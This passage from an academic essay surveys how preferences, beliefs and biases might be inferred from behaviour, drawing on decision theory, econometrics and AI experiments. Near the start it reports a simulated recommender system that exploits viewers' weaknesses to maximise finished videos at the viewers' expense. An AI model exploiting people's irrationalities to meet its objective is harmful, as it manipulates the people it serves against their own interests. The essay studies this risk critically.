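Gorman and Armstrong have a different reason to avoid separating preferences from biases: an AI that learns people's biases can exploit them. An AI that knows only what people want has to offer them something of value to get its way, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can get its way without giving them anything. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know human irrationalities than human values, and that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour.

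Their simulated video recommender illustrates the danger. The chance that a viewer finishes a video is

exp(−d² − t²)

where d is the distance between the video and the viewer's tastes, and t is the distance between the video's tricks and the viewer's weaknesses. The value of watching is 10 − 100d², compared with 0 for doing something else. Take one video with d² = 0.05 and t² = 0.60, and another with d² = 0.15 and t² = 0.10. The viewer has a 52% chance of finishing the first, which is worth 5 to them, and a 78% chance of finishing the second, which is worth −5. A system that earns its reward from finished videos will choose the second.

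One simulated system started with information only about viewers' tastes, and another with information only about their weaknesses. They were equally good at getting people to finish videos, because the formula treats tastes and weaknesses alike. The system with information about tastes did less harm at first, but both kept learning from what people watched and moved towards the harmful behaviour of the system that started with full information.

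A system's lack of information about people's weaknesses therefore protected the viewers only for a while. The one system that benefited them picked the videos they would most enjoy, which didn't require that information. This is better evidence for changing a system's objective than for keeping the information from it. Keeping it from a system would be difficult anyway, since a system with data on what someone wants and what they do can calculate where they go wrong.

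### Which responses to trust

A system that learns values directly still has to learn them from something people say or do. Gorman and Armstrong accept that people often don't say what they really want, and that their choices are also unreliable because irrelevant details sway them. Netflix once ran a competition to predict how viewers would rate films, then found that what people watched was more useful for its business. Ratings and viewing can disagree, since a viewer might give five stars to a documentary she never finished and two stars to a series she watched until three in the morning.

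Gorman and Armstrong also cite an experiment that identified "negative engagement", where users clicked more because they could not easily find what they needed. A system that took every click as a sign of interest would make the service worse. To discount those clicks, someone has to recognise them as signs of frustration, which means judging which behaviour expresses a want.

Such judgements can be much simpler than a full theory of human error. For example, telling the system to trust a person's ratings more than their late-night viewing may be good enough for recommending films. But the system's recommendations will reflect whatever distorts the ratings, such as a wish to seem cultured, unless someone adds an assumption to correct for it.

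Gorman and Armstrong's own simulation contains assumptions of this kind. They decided in advance that a video's genre, storyline and characters appeal to viewers' preferences, while cliffhangers exploit their irrationality. Some viewers love cliffhangers, but under this classification a system that gave them one would be exploiting them.

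## Whether choices separate beliefs from preferences in a rational person

A person with no biases would be much easier to interpret. Her choices would be consistent, she would weigh each outcome by how likely she thinks it is, and she would always pick the best option available. An observer would only have to separate her beliefs from her preferences. Economists usually hold that her bets reveal both.

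### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known argument for that view. He described decisions in terms of *states*, which are ways the world might turn out, and *acts*, which assign a prize to each state. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains is an act. So is keeping 50p in your pocket, which gives the same prize in every state.

Savage listed axioms that a person's preferences between acts should satisfy to be consistent. She can rank any two acts, and her rankings are never circular. If two acts give the same prize when it is dry, that prize doesn't affect her choice between them. If she prefers £1 to 50p, she does so whether it is rainy or dry. If she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads when the prize is £1, she would still rather bet on rain when the prize is £100.

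He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if she had a probability p for each state and a utility u for each prize. She finds act f at least as good as act g exactly when

Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s))

where the sum runs over the states s, and f(s) is the prize that f gives in state s. Only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. The utilities can differ only in their zero and their unit. So the theorem seems to extract beliefs and preferences from choices alone. Frank Ramsey had an earlier method with the same aim, which Davidson took as a model for interpreting speech.

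But the formula gives each prize the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probabilities are unique only on the implicit assumption that an act with the same prize in every state also has the same utility in every state. For example, £1 must be worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. The axioms don't guarantee this, because they require her to prefer £1 to 50p in both kinds of weather, but not by the same amount.

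### Two people who make the same bets

Ana and Beth will each pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Ana thinks the probability of rain is 0.5, and money is worth the same to her in any weather. Beth thinks it is only 0.25, but she has no coat and would need a taxi home, so money is worth three times as much to her in the rain.

To check Beth's price, let p be the probability of rain and k the value of money in the rain relative to the dry. The highest price worth paying is

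pk / (pk + 1 − p)

For Beth, pk is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and 1 − p is also 0.75, so the price is 0.75 / 1.5, or 50 pence.

More bets would not help. Any bet that pays x if it rains and y if it doesn't is worth 0.5x + 0.5y to Ana and 0.75x + 0.75y to Beth. Beth's value is always one and a half times Ana's, so they rank every possible bet in the same order.

Baccelli (2021) generalises this in *Expected Utility in 3D*. An observer can replace a person's probabilities with any others that give every state some chance, and rescale the value of prizes in each state so that the predicted choices stay the same. The observer could even assign everyone the same beliefs. Someone who pays 80p for the rain ticket and someone who pays only 20p may both think rain has probability 0.5, if money is worth four times as much in the rain as in the dry to the first person, and the reverse is true for the second.

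Choices don't even show which events a person considers possible. If a man won't pay a penny for a ticket that pays £1 if the world ends tomorrow, he may be sure it won't, or he may think it probably will and that a pound would then be useless.

The observer can recover more about the person's preferences than about their beliefs. Baccelli notes that rescaling the values changes neither the ranking of prizes within each state (leaving aside states that the person treats as impossible) nor the person's attitude to risk. But the observer can't recover how much a prize in one state is worth compared with the same prize in another.

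That comparison matters to a helper who knows more than the person being helped. Suppose a friend has a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 40%, and can buy tickets for Ana and Beth at 50p each. At that probability, a ticket is worth 40p to Ana and 67p to Beth, so the friend should buy one only for Beth. A friend who knew only their betting records would have no reason to treat them differently.

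### Extra data that would separate them

Telling both women the forecast would work if they believed it, because Ana would then pay 40p and Beth 67p. But the observer would have to assume they believed it, just as the experimenter had to assume the café-goer believed the message about the café.

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, instead add preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. An interviewer might ask, "What would you pay if the chance of rain were exactly one half?" Ana would still say 50p, but Beth would say 75p. Since the question fixes p, Beth's answer shows that k is 3, and the 50p she pays in real life then shows that she thinks rain has probability 0.25. However, the researcher's choice of hypothetical distribution is arbitrary, and according to *On the determination of subjective probability by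 choices*, the method therefore does not guarantee a unique answer.

A related method does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) supposes that the person can also rank lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. For example, one lottery gives an even chance of "rain and £1" or "dry and nothing", and another gives an even chance of "rain and nothing" or "dry and £1". Rain is equally likely in both, so a dislike of getting wet can't affect the choice. Ana doesn't mind which she gets, while Beth prefers the first, where the pound comes with the rain. The method assumes that within each state these rankings agree with the person's ordinary bets. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* adds that this method and the classic theorems may assign different probabilities even when a person's choices look state-independent, and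 argues that the method's probabilities are the ones that correctly describe the person's beliefs.

No experimenter can actually run such a lottery, because nobody can award rain as a prize, so the data have to be answers to questions about imaginary choices. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead accept that choices are compatible with many probability distributions, and give an economic argument for calling one of them the person's beliefs.

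The economist Jacques Drèze studied events that people can influence. If a manager works hard to bring about a good year even though her pay is the same in good years and bad, she must care about the good year for its own sake. An observer can't get that kind of evidence from bets on the weather, because people can't influence it.

Baccelli argues that influence isn't enough in general, because it takes effort, and the observer can't see how much that effort lowers the value of the payoffs. In his example, an act pays 49, 25 or 1 depending on which of three states occurs, and the person considers it as good as a certain 25. She may think the states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and value each payoff at its face amount, which gives an average of 25. Or she may believe she can improve the odds to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but only with effort that makes each payoff worth just its square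 root to her. The average square root is then 5, which is the square root of 25, so she again considers the act as good as a certain 25. If the better odds and the effort cancel out like this for every act, her choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the observer has no sign that she thinks she can influence anything.

### Choices that pay off later

Economists face the same problem when they study decisions with delayed consequences, such as whether to stay in education or when to retire. They use *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options and takes the future into account. The *discount factor*, δ, measures how much the person values a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now, from 0 (ignoring the future) to 1 (valuing both equally).

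Suppose that 73% of workers take an evening course, which leads to a pay rise worth 2 units next year. In the noisily rational model with β set to 1, the course is then worth 1 unit more to them than staying at home. Economists usually treat the randomness as passing tastes that they can't observe, so these workers are still fully rational. The 1 unit is the enjoyment of the course plus 2δ. If δ is 0, the workers enjoy the course and don't care about the pay rise. If δ is 0.9, the enjoyment is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so they dislike the course and take it for the money.

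John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not in general identify models of this kind. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what is missing. Before researchers can estimate how much people value each option, they have to fix

- the discount factor;
- the probability distribution of the passing tastes;
- the value of one reference option, such as staying at home, both now and in the future.

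Once these are fixed, only one set of values for the other options fits the data, but fixing them differently gives another set that fits equally well. Beliefs aren't on the list because Magnac and Thesmar assume that people have perfect expectations, meaning that they know the true probability of everything that might happen next.

In a one-off choice, only differences in value matter, so the researcher can safely set the value of a reference option, such as staying at home, to zero. In a sequence of choices, the researcher has to set that value for every situation and every period. Setting it to zero throughout implies that a year at home is worth the same to someone who is ill as to someone who is well. This is the same hidden assumption that Savage makes, but applied to one option instead of every prize.

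Magnac and Thesmar found that two common assumptions, a known final date and an option that people can never leave once they choose it, do not help identify the rest of the model. Hidden differences between people make identification harder. If the population contains two types that the researcher can't tell apart, the behaviour attributed to one of them is almost arbitrary.

It can help to assume an *exclusion restriction*, meaning that some circumstance changes the future but not the present. Suppose workers at another firm enjoy the course exactly as much, but their pay rise is worth 4 units. If δ is 0, 73% of them will enrol too. If δ is 0.9, the course is worth −0.8 + 3.6 = 2.8 units more than staying at home, and 94% will enrol. δ can therefore be inferred from the difference between the firms, provided that the enjoyment is the same at both. This example is unusually easy because the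 value of the pay rise is given. In a real application, later benefits depend on later choices and on the discount factor itself. Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that an exclusion restriction does not in general yield a single discount factor, contrary to a common intuition. They add that researchers usually just choose a value for it rather than estimate it.

Not every prediction depends on δ. If the first firm offered an unexpected one-off bonus worth 1 unit for enrolling, the course would be worth 2 units more than staying at home whatever δ was, and 88% would enrol. A researcher who only wants to know the effect of the bonus therefore doesn't need to determine the workers' preferences. If the firm halved the pay rise instead, enrolment would stay at 73% with δ at 0 but fall to about 52% with δ at 0.9. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues give examples of both kinds of prediction, including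 some from a study of how farmers use land.

### Asking people what they expect

Most of these studies assume what people believe. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that such assumptions are often highly implausible. A teenager who wants to know how much a degree will raise her earnings faces the same problem as labour economists, who have studied the question for decades and still disagree. Researchers also disagree about what teenagers believe. Some have assumed that students expect to earn the average income of earlier graduates, while others have assumed that students correctly allow for their own ability.

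Which of these assumptions a researcher makes can change what they conclude about preferences. Suppose more able students gain more from a degree but don't know it, so they are no more likely to enrol than other students. A researcher who assumes they do know may wrongly infer that students don't care about earnings, as Manski showed with a simple model.

Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents such questions about losing their jobs, their future incomes, the stock market and how they will vote.

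Manski uses the ultimatum game to illustrate what the answers could add. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money, say $12. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that proposers care about fairness. He compares selfish proposers, who maximise their own expected payoff, with fair-minded ones, who maximise the expected product of the two payoffs. The best offer also depends on how the proposer expects the responder to react.

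| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six kinds of proposer offer $6, so the experimenter can infer little about fairness from that offer alone. Suppose the experimenter also asks a proposer who offered $6 how likely various offers were to succeed. Depending on her answer, the experimenter can infer opposite preferences from the same offer. If she says that even an offer of nothing had a 50% chance, she is fair-minded, because a selfish person with that belief would have offered $3. If she says that only the full $12 was certain to succeed, she is selfish, because a fair-minded person would have offered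 $8. If she gives the expectations in the middle row, the experimenter still can't tell which she is.

An answer is also behaviour, so asking people what they believe is open to the same objection as asking the smoker what they approve of. If Beth says that the chance of rain is 25%, an observer can suppose that she believes it is 50% and halves every probability she reports. Manski mostly assumes that the answers reflect what people believe, though he also considers that beliefs may be too vague for a single number and suggests letting people give a range.

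Paying people for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A common scheme pays £1 minus the square of the error, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Someone who values money equally whether or not it rains does best by reporting her true probability. But the payment is a bet on the weather, and Beth cares three times as much about her winnings when it rains, so her best report is 50%, the same as Ana's. The observer has to rely on Beth to be honest when she has nothing to gain from it.

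This seems reasonable to rely on. People have little reason to lie to a survey about the weather, and a rule that halves every stated probability is far-fetched. But these are judgements about people that the observer brings to the data.

### How many assumptions, and of what kind

Assuming that a person is perfectly rational excludes nearly all the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann allowed, including the indifferent and anti-greedy ones, but it still doesn't let an observer tell Ana from Beth. Because both women are already perfectly rational, the observer needs at least one more assumption, which must be about what people believe or value.

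In the ticket example, one such assumption is enough. If an observer assumes that money is worth the same to a person in all weathers, he can work out what she believes about rain. If he assumes instead that her stated probability is sincere, or that she trusts the forecast, he can work out how much money is worth to her in the rain. With ten states instead of two, the observer lacks nine numbers instead of one, but he can still find all nine by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. This supports the optimists' hope that a few general assumptions could supply much of the missing information.

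But the general statements have exceptions. Money is worth more to Beth in the rain, and it may be worth more to most people after a house fire. If the observer applies them to Beth anyway, it will get a precise but wrong estimate of what she believes, and it won't be able to detect the error from her bets. A friend who noticed that she had no coat could tell she was an exception, but a machine would also need to know what coats and taxis are for, and that Beth minds getting wet.

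## Experiments that infer beliefs, preferences and biases together

Several research groups have built some assumptions about people into an algorithm, shown it behaviour, and checked how much it could infer about the beliefs, preferences and biases that the assumptions left open.

Psychologists began by allowing for false beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relates their methods to those of economists and computer scientists, describes a framework called Bayesian theory of mind. It models people as planning sensibly from information that may be wrong. This covers the café-goer who hasn't heard that the café has closed, but not someone who knows all the facts and gives in to temptation.

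### A diner who changes her mind

In 2015, Evans and colleagues added temptation in the form of *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard model of why people abandon their own plans. In this model, a reward that is d steps away has the value

points / (1 + k·d)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Let k be 1. Suppose a diner can get 6 points at a doughnut shop, or walk three steps further to a vegetarian café and get 10.

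| Steps to the shop | Value of doughnuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| 4 | 6/5 = 1.20 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |

She sets out for the café, but about three steps from the doughnut shop she changes her mind and eats doughnuts. She has learned nothing on the way, and the café would still give her more points. This reversal can't happen if each step of delay cuts a reward's value by the same fraction, as economists usually assume. With a cut of 10% per step, the café is worth about 1.2 times as much as the doughnuts from any distance.

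Evans and colleagues simulated two kinds of diner with this weakness. A *naive* diner expects to stick to her plan, so she walks up to the shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* diner foresees this and looks for a route that avoids the shop. If that route is one step longer, the café is worth 10/11, or 0.91, from the starting point. This is more than the 0.86 she would get by ending up at the shop, so she takes the detour. If the detour is two steps longer, the café is worth only 0.83, and she goes straight to the doughnut shop.

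An observer can run the same arithmetic backwards. Suppose a naive diner sets out for the café and then goes into the shop, and doughnuts are worth 6 to her. The café must be worth more than 8.6, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 24, or she would have walked past the shop. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would probably conclude that she likes doughnuts better. (In the simulation, the observer can tell that she wasn't after doughnuts from the start, because she passed up a closer branch of the same chain.)

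The algorithm of Evans and colleagues has more unknowns to infer: how much the diner likes each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether she discounts hyperbolically and foresees it, how large k is, and how noisily she chooses. It starts by treating all values within a fixed range as equally probable, then gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed walks likely. It uses no labelled examples. For a diner who ended up at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café visit as noise.

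There was no true answer to check this against, so Evans and colleagues asked people. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out an even split. The other comparisons are more informative. In one, 120 people knew that the diner had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm ranked the explanations in a similar way. Temptation fits these walks only if the café's value lies in a narrow range, which makes it a less likely explanation when nothing else is known about the diner.

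This is good evidence that the algorithm's assumptions resemble the ones people use. It is weaker evidence that those assumptions are true, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human judgement. They also had to write hyperbolic discounting into the algorithm by hand, and nobody has a complete list of human biases to write in.

### Learning the biases instead of listing them

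Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a neural network learn the planner, including its biases, from behaviour without a predefined list of possible biases. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that could explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

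Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that an agent's preferences and biases can't be inferred together from its behaviour without further assumptions. Shah et al. (2019) assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption doesn't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that they know what it wants in some of the tasks.

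The method that assumes near-optimal behaviour first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network's planning and its reward estimates together. The method that uses known rewards trained the planning part of the network on tasks with known rewards, froze it, and then inferred the rewards in the other tasks.

All the agents were simulated, so the true rewards were known. They moved around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. One agent was optimal. Two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. Another could plan only a few steps ahead, and two more overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. Each of these six was simulated with and without noise, making twelve agents in total. The network was given 8,000 mazes for each agent. In the version with known rewards,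 7,000 of these were labelled with their complete reward functions. The version that assumed near-optimality had no labels, but was also trained on 7,000 simulated examples of perfect planning.

The score was the percentage of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function.

| Source of the planner | All 12 agents | Optimal agent | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with noise |
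|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Network, learns with neither | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact formula, assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

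The network trained with neither extra assumption inferred worthless rewards, as expected from the theorem, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, against 62% and 64% for the networks trained with extra assumptions. Anyone choosing among these networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had inferred worthless rewards.

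Knowing the rewards in 7,000 mazes raised the average score by only about 3 points over assuming near-optimality. Rohin Shah told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, in a 2020 interview that he had expected a much larger benefit. But knowing the rewards helped a great deal with the noisy discounters, raising the score for the naive one from about 76% to 98%.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but they thought the inaccuracy of planning with a neural network outweighed this benefit. They based that judgement on the optimal agent, for which an exact formula scored 98%, about 10 points more than the networks. Their averages across all twelve agents are more favourable to learning, because the exact formula scored only 72%. It assumed an agent without noise and did very badly when there was some. An exact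 formula that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not report one.

The test was also forgiving. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased agent that eventually reaches that square shows which one it is, however badly it plans its route. This may be why the exact formula scored 96% for the naive discounter without noise, even though the formula was wrong about how that agent planned.

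These results are from 2019 and use a type of network that dates from 2016. The 10-point loss came from those networks' inaccurate planning, so better networks could reduce it. They would not remove the need for near-optimality or known rewards, which comes from the theorem.

### Supplying the preferences and inferring the mistakes

Two studies from 2025 make the problem easier by telling the algorithm everything the agent wants.

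Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated an agent with a poor memory. The agent sees an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, then has to walk to the arm that matches the object. Its memory of the object may fade or change on the way, so it may walk to the wrong arm, which is sensible given what it remembers. An observer who assumed a perfect memory and didn't know the goal would take this for a preference for the wrong arm.

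Zhu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of guesses about how fast the agent forgets and, for each guess, many simulated versions of what the agent now remembers. After each step the agent takes, the algorithm gives more weight to the versions in which that step was likely. It recovered the true rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps without any labels. But it had been given the layout of the maze, the rewards and the general form of the forgetting, so it had to infer only the rate and the current contents of memory.

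*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models mistakes that come from attention. A simulated driver gets 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car or 10 for hitting a traffic cone. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. The driver can't attend to everything, so it tends to notice what matters most for its plan. It may also habitually overlook certain things, as someone from southern California might overlook ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

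Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with known biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. They recovered the tendency to overlook cones well, but the tendency to overlook parked cars less well. A driver can lose 100 points by failing to notice a parked car, so drivers with that tendency often check for parked cars anyway, and then drive just like those without it. They later applied the method to traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the driving they analysed was still synthetic.

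Both methods attribute every departure from good planning to memory or attention, because they let nothing else vary. That is reasonable for a driver who obviously wants to avoid a crash, but it would not work for the smoker, whose preferences are in question.

### Wants and beliefs from labelled walks

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (November 2026) use many labels to infer both wants and beliefs. They simulate people walking around an area with 24 places, four for each of six purposes: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each simulated person has fixed preferences and a list of places they believe are open. All the places are in fact open, so the only possible false belief is that a place has closed. For each walk, the person picks a purpose, chooses a place for it from those they believe are open, and takes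 a nearly direct route there.

A neural network learned from 2,040 of these walks by 15 people. Each walk was labelled with the person's true preferences over the 24 places, whether they believed each place was open, and their destination. This gave almost 49,000 belief labels, but only eight different patterns of belief. After training, the network received only unlabelled walks: ten earlier ones by the same person, five recent ones, and the current one so far.

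The main clue to a false belief is a change in habits. If someone often ate at a certain place but hasn't been there lately, they may think it has closed. A real person may instead have stopped liking the food. The simulation excludes this explanation because preferences in it never change, which is an extreme version of Armstrong's assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

The network recovered preferences much better than beliefs. Its estimates of people's preferences were fairly close to the truth on new walks by the people it had trained on. Its estimates of their beliefs were right about 76% of the time, but accuracy is hard to interpret here because people believed about 86% of places were open, so always answering "open" would have been right more often. Doering and colleagues therefore rely on the F1 score, which combines the share of places marked as believed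 closed that people did believe were closed with the share of all believed-closed places that the network found. The network scored about 0.39 out of a possible 1 on new walks, while always answering "open" scores 0.

Always answering "closed" is a more demanding baseline. It finds every false belief but raises many false alarms, and scores about 0.24. So the network had learned something about beliefs, but not much. Doering and colleagues suspected that it had too few false beliefs to learn from, so they ran a version in which people wrongly believed about 30% of places to be closed. The network's score rose to 0.52. But always answering "closed" would score about 0.46 in that version, so the network's lead shrank, and most of the improvement seems to come from false beliefs being more common.

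They also tested whether the network used its estimates properly. It predicts the destination from the current walk and its own estimates of the person's wants and beliefs, so they edited an estimate halfway through a walk and checked how the prediction changed. Replacing someone's wants with a desire for food, for example, should make food places more probable. Such edits raised the probability of the new purpose by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. Editing the beliefs to mark the destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for people from the training set and 2.4 for new people. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation walks to a place they believe has closed.

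Accurate predictions did not depend on accurate belief estimates either. Halfway through a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, against 4% for random guessing. When Doering and colleagues removed the part that estimates beliefs, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of 36%. Removing the part that estimates what people want made accuracy much worse. Training a network only to predict where people go would therefore have done little to make it infer what they believed.

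Doering and colleagues show that a network can learn to separate preferences from one kind of false belief, with uneven success, after being shown the correct answers thousands of times. They make "no claim of unsupervised identifiability", meaning that they don't claim a network could do this without being shown the answers. The study barely addresses bias, because its simulated people choose sensibly given their beliefs.

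### Language models with instructions about what to want

Language models are a step closer to people because researchers can give them goals in ordinary words but don't write how they choose. In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts studied three models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games about money and the environment under 24 profiles, and also without a profile. Each profile told the model what to care about, such as its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality or the environment.

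One game was about contributing to a public good, one about preventing a shared loss, and one about using a common resource without exhausting it. Each game lasted up to five rounds, and in each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10. Each model played 1,400 times per game and profile, in 500 scenarios.

Abels and colleagues describe a player's preferences with the formula

U = { m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + e·E } / 10

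X and Y are the earnings of the player and the partner, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much the player cares about earnings, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the player's concern for earnings that goes to the partner's earnings. Five more numbers describe how the player departs from the best choice: how noisily it chooses, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random.

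An example from the public goods game shows why they estimate all of these together. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to the player and gives 0.7 to the partner, and the partner always copies the player's previous move. There are two rounds, and the environment isn't affected. Contributing a token in round one costs the player 0.4, but the partner then contributes one more token in round two, which gives the player 0.7. A selfish player who considers both rounds will contribute in round one. A player who considers only the current round but cares equally about both players will also contribute, since the partner gains more than the player loses.

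The last round should distinguish a selfish player from a generous one, because a selfish player has no further reason to contribute. But a selfish player with a strong tendency to repeat its previous move may contribute again and so look generous. A one-round game removes this ambiguity because there is no earlier move to repeat. Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the returns and the partner's behaviour so that explanations that predict the same behaviour in one scenario would predict different behaviour in another.

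They fitted the model without labels but could compare its estimates with the instructions. For the 23 profiles with a definite target, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. The estimates captured broad priorities better than exact proportions. For example, the average estimated weight on earnings was 0.47 for profiles meant to give it a third of the weight and 0.48 for those meant to give it half.

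However, a language model's instructions may not match its actual preferences. Models instructed to value only the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a common resource. They may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or the formula may describe their choices there less well. The researchers can't check which explanation is right, because they don't know the models' actual preferences as they knew the simulated driver's bias.

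Testing a model's predictions helps somewhat in separating preferences from errors. Abels and colleagues' model predicted new choices better when they fitted both than when they fixed the preferences at the intended values and fitted only the errors, or fitted the preferences and allowed no errors. A model fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the player followed its instructions perfectly. Accurate prediction across games is better evidence than a good fit within one game, because a habit mistaken for generosity would probably lead to wrong predictions once the rules changed.

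Questionnaire results did not carry over as well. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests, mostly from economics and psychology, where they are used to measure people's preferences, such as choosing how to divide money with a stranger. Without a profile, all three models valued the other person's earnings about as much as their own in the tests, but gave them almost no weight in the games. The difference remained in the games' final round, so trouble with planning ahead can't fully explain it. Sammy Martin's proposal for comparing acts with approval would attribute such a gap to bias in one of the two settings, but the models' preferences could equally depend on the setting.

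The players also knew from the instructions exactly how their partner would behave, so Abels and colleagues never had to infer beliefs. They warn that with an unknown partner, a player's wrong expectations could distort the estimate of that player's preferences. They add that even in their own games, joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making.

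### Finding labels for people

None of these researchers used real people's behaviour to infer what those people wanted and then checked the answer. People took part only in the study by Evans and colleagues, where they judged a simulated diner. In the work on memory and attention, the simulated agents chose by the same formulas that the algorithms used to interpret their choices. The good results there mean that a modest amount of behaviour can determine the unknown numbers in a formula that is otherwise correct. Nobody has the correct formula for a person, and small errors in it can matter a good deal.

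Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes for the labels that people can't provide. The places someone visits could stand in for what they want. To infer beliefs, researchers could look at people who change their route only after a transport company announces a disruption, since the change suggests what they knew and when. Doering and colleagues expect such signals to be noisy for any one person but perhaps useful across many. However, counting visits as wants would misread someone who goes to a café out of habit, and the announcement is informative only about people who saw and believed it.

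Filan mentioned paying people in lottery tickets as a way to give them known rewards. Money doesn't work as well, because a second £100 may be worth less to someone than the first. Two lottery tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. Researchers could use tickets as the rewards in a maze, learn how a person plans, and then use that model of their planning to infer what the person wants elsewhere. But people who misjudge small probabilities may not value two tickets twice as much as one, in which case the researchers would be wrong about the rewards.

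This plan also assumes that people have the same biases in the maze as in the rest of their lives. Shah and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, a smoker might be perfectly patient about lottery tickets, and an algorithm that used the same planner to interpret their smoking would infer that they want to smoke.

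## What happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of how people choose will be exactly right, whether researchers write it by hand or learn it from how people behave when playing for lottery tickets. Optimists about inferring preferences from behaviour therefore need approximately correct assumptions to give approximately correct preferences. Skalse and Abate tested mathematically whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. They did this for the standard models of behaviour, including strict optimality and noisy rationality.

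### When two reward functions count as the same

Finding out how much slightly wrong assumptions matter requires a way to measure how wrong a reward function is. Comparing the scores directly doesn't work. Scoring the café at 100 and home at 0 leads to the same behaviour as scoring them at 1 and 0, despite the large difference in the numbers. With home still at 0, changing the café's score from 0.01 to −0.01 barely changes the numbers, but it makes staying in better than going out.

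Skalse and Abate therefore compare reward functions by how they rank policies. Two reward functions are equivalent in the looser sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter sense matters when a helper can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

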